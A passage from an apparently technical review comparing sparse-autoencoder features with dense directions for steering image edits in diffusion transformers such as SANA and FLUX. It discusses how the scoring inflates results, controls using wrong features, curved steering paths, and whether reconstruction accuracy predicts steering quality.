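With the best SAE, a single feature achieved 86% of the dense direction's gain on both SANA models and 78% on Nitro. Contrastive matching beat direct matching for every SAE on every generator (45 comparisons), though the advantage on Nitro was sometimes tiny. Colours and patterns were easier to change than shape or state.

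A larger gain on the target did not reliably come with less change to the rest of the image. Contrastive matching reduced change outside the target for 14 of the 15 SAEs on Nitro and 8 on SANA-Sprint, but increased it for all 15 on SANA. On both SANA models, the dense direction produced a larger gain and less change outside the target than any SAE with contrastive matching. On Nitro, the SAE features changed the rest of the image slightly less than the dense direction did, but also had less effect on the target.

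The dense direction requires generating a target picture first, so it isn't practical when the user has only a request. The user could keep that target picture instead of editing the original, but its surroundings usually differ from the original much more than an edited picture's do. On SANA-Sprint, the change in the surroundings was 0.393 for the target picture, 0.147 for the dense direction and 0.166 for the best SAE.

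### How the scoring flatters the results

Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths, from 0.05 to 1.5, and for each case reported the one with the highest target gain. Reporting the highest of ten uneven scores tends to overstate how well a method works, and a single preset strength would do worse. A user could do the same, since computing the score doesn't require a target picture, but would have to generate ten pictures for each edit.

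The dense direction had the same advantage, so the 86% is a fairer comparison than the gains themselves. On SANA-Sprint, the dense direction scored slightly higher than a new picture generated from the full target prompt, which involved no choice of strength.

The benchmark also used SigLIP 2 to select the feature, choose the strength and score the result. An edit that SigLIP 2 scores highly but that looks wrong to a person would do well at every stage. Neither measure checks for noise inside the object, so a grainy red dress could score well. The benchmark has no control using a randomly chosen feature, which would show how much gain almost any direction can produce with the best of ten strengths.

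Xu and colleagues did use such a control when they suppressed ten artistic styles. With the SAE they selected for SANA-Sprint, editing a style's own feature stopped a classifier from recognising the style in 53.8% of pictures. Editing another style's feature did so in 3.5%, which is no higher than the classifier's error rate on unedited pictures. This is good evidence that the feature itself mattered, though they selected the SAE using the same test pictures. The success rate ranged from 100% for mosaics to 2.5% for neon lines.

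Another SAE for SANA-Sprint scored much higher at removing styles, but much of that was probably general damage to the pictures. The classifier failed to recognise the style in 89% of pictures, but editing the wrong feature had the same effect in 49.5%. A classifier also recognised the object in only 57.8% of plain pictures made with the edit. Without the wrong-feature control, this SAE would have looked like one of the two best for removing styles from this model's pictures.

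### When more strength adds only side effects

When Xu and colleagues raised the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 in one "red dress" example, the target score did not rise, but the change outside the dress nearly doubled. Choosing strengths by target gain gives little protection against this, because outside change is used only to break ties. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* describes a cap on the size of its edits "to avoid generation collapse".

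Such side effects may occur because a concept doesn't follow a straight line through the activations. Butt and colleagues tested this in FLUX with dense directions. They generated images from series of prompts, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, starting from the same noise each time. The activations for the middle stages lay well away from the line between the two ends. As they increased the steering strength along a straight direction, the hair stayed straight at first, then suddenly became curly.

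Their alternative fits a curve $g(z)$ through the stages, where $z$ is the position along the concept. To steer, they estimate the picture's current position and add

$$g(z+\alpha) - g(z)$$

so the direction of the edit depends on how far the picture has already moved. If the curve is a straight line, this is ordinary steering.

In one-step FLUX.1 Schnell, FID relative to pictures prompted for each stage was 47.9 with the straight direction and 28.6 with the curve. Some of that gap may come from skipped stages rather than damaged pictures, because the reference pictures include every stage. The sample pictures are clearer evidence of damage. Butt and colleagues fitted both methods to only the first three stages of hair, then extended the edits past those stages. The curve produced curly and coily hair, while the straight direction led to artifacts.

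An SAE feature's decoder direction is also straight, so raising one feature may cause the same problem. An SAE might instead represent the stages with several features, and a user would then have to switch from one to the next. Butt and colleagues didn't test SAE features.

### Does better reconstruction mean better steering?

Researchers often judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) reported a cosine similarity of about 0.97 between a PixArt transformer's activations and their reconstructions. It also reported that the generator's denoising error stayed close to its original level when the reconstructions replaced the activations. This is a better test than comparing activations alone because it involves the generator, but it doesn't show what happens when someone turns up a single feature.

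Xu and colleagues found an extreme case of good reconstruction with few usable features. One top-k SAE on an early layer of Nitro explained 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its features, or about 280 of 18,432. In a sample of its features, only 0.5% were active in enough pictures for matching, so a user's request would have almost nothing to match.

They didn't test steering on that layer, but their results for the middle layer allow a direct comparison. The table gives the range across the five SAEs of each type, with contrastive matching. L1 SAEs use the size penalty described at the start, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and set values below it to zero.

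| SAE type | SANA-Sprint, variance explained | SANA-Sprint, target gain | Nitro, variance explained | Nitro, target gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 93.9–94.6% | 30.1–33.4 | 92.7–93.5% | 21.7–22.6 |
| Top-k | 96.3–96.5% | 30.4–32.1 | 97.2–97.3% | 17.7–20.9 |
| JumpReLU | 95.8–97.4% | 25.6–31.1 | 95.9–96.8% | 16.2–21.3 |

On Nitro, all five L1 SAEs reconstructed worse than the other ten and steered better than all of them. On SANA-Sprint, the L1 SAEs again had the worst reconstruction, but one of them had the highest gain. The SAE types also differ in how many features are active at once, so worse reconstruction may not be the cause of better steering. On both generators, choosing the SAE with the highest explained variance would have missed the best one for steering.

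The number of usable features is a better warning sign, but only when it is very low. The three SAEs with the fewest usable features steered worst on every generator. For L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, starting training from the average activation, as Simon and colleagues recommend, made 1.8 to 4.4 times as many features usable and improved steering in 22 of 24 comparisons. Above very low counts, more usable features didn't guarantee better steering. On Nitro, an L1 SAE with 1,583 usable features had a gain of 22.6, while a top-k SAE with 18,189 had a gain of 18.5.

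Reconstruction accuracy may still matter despite these results. All the SAEs in the table explained more than 92% of the variance, and the edit kept the residual, so their reconstruction errors never reached the images. With plain decoding, the more accurate SAEs might have had an advantage. When the edit keeps the residual, a small steering test is a better way to choose between SAEs than a difference of a few points in explained variance.
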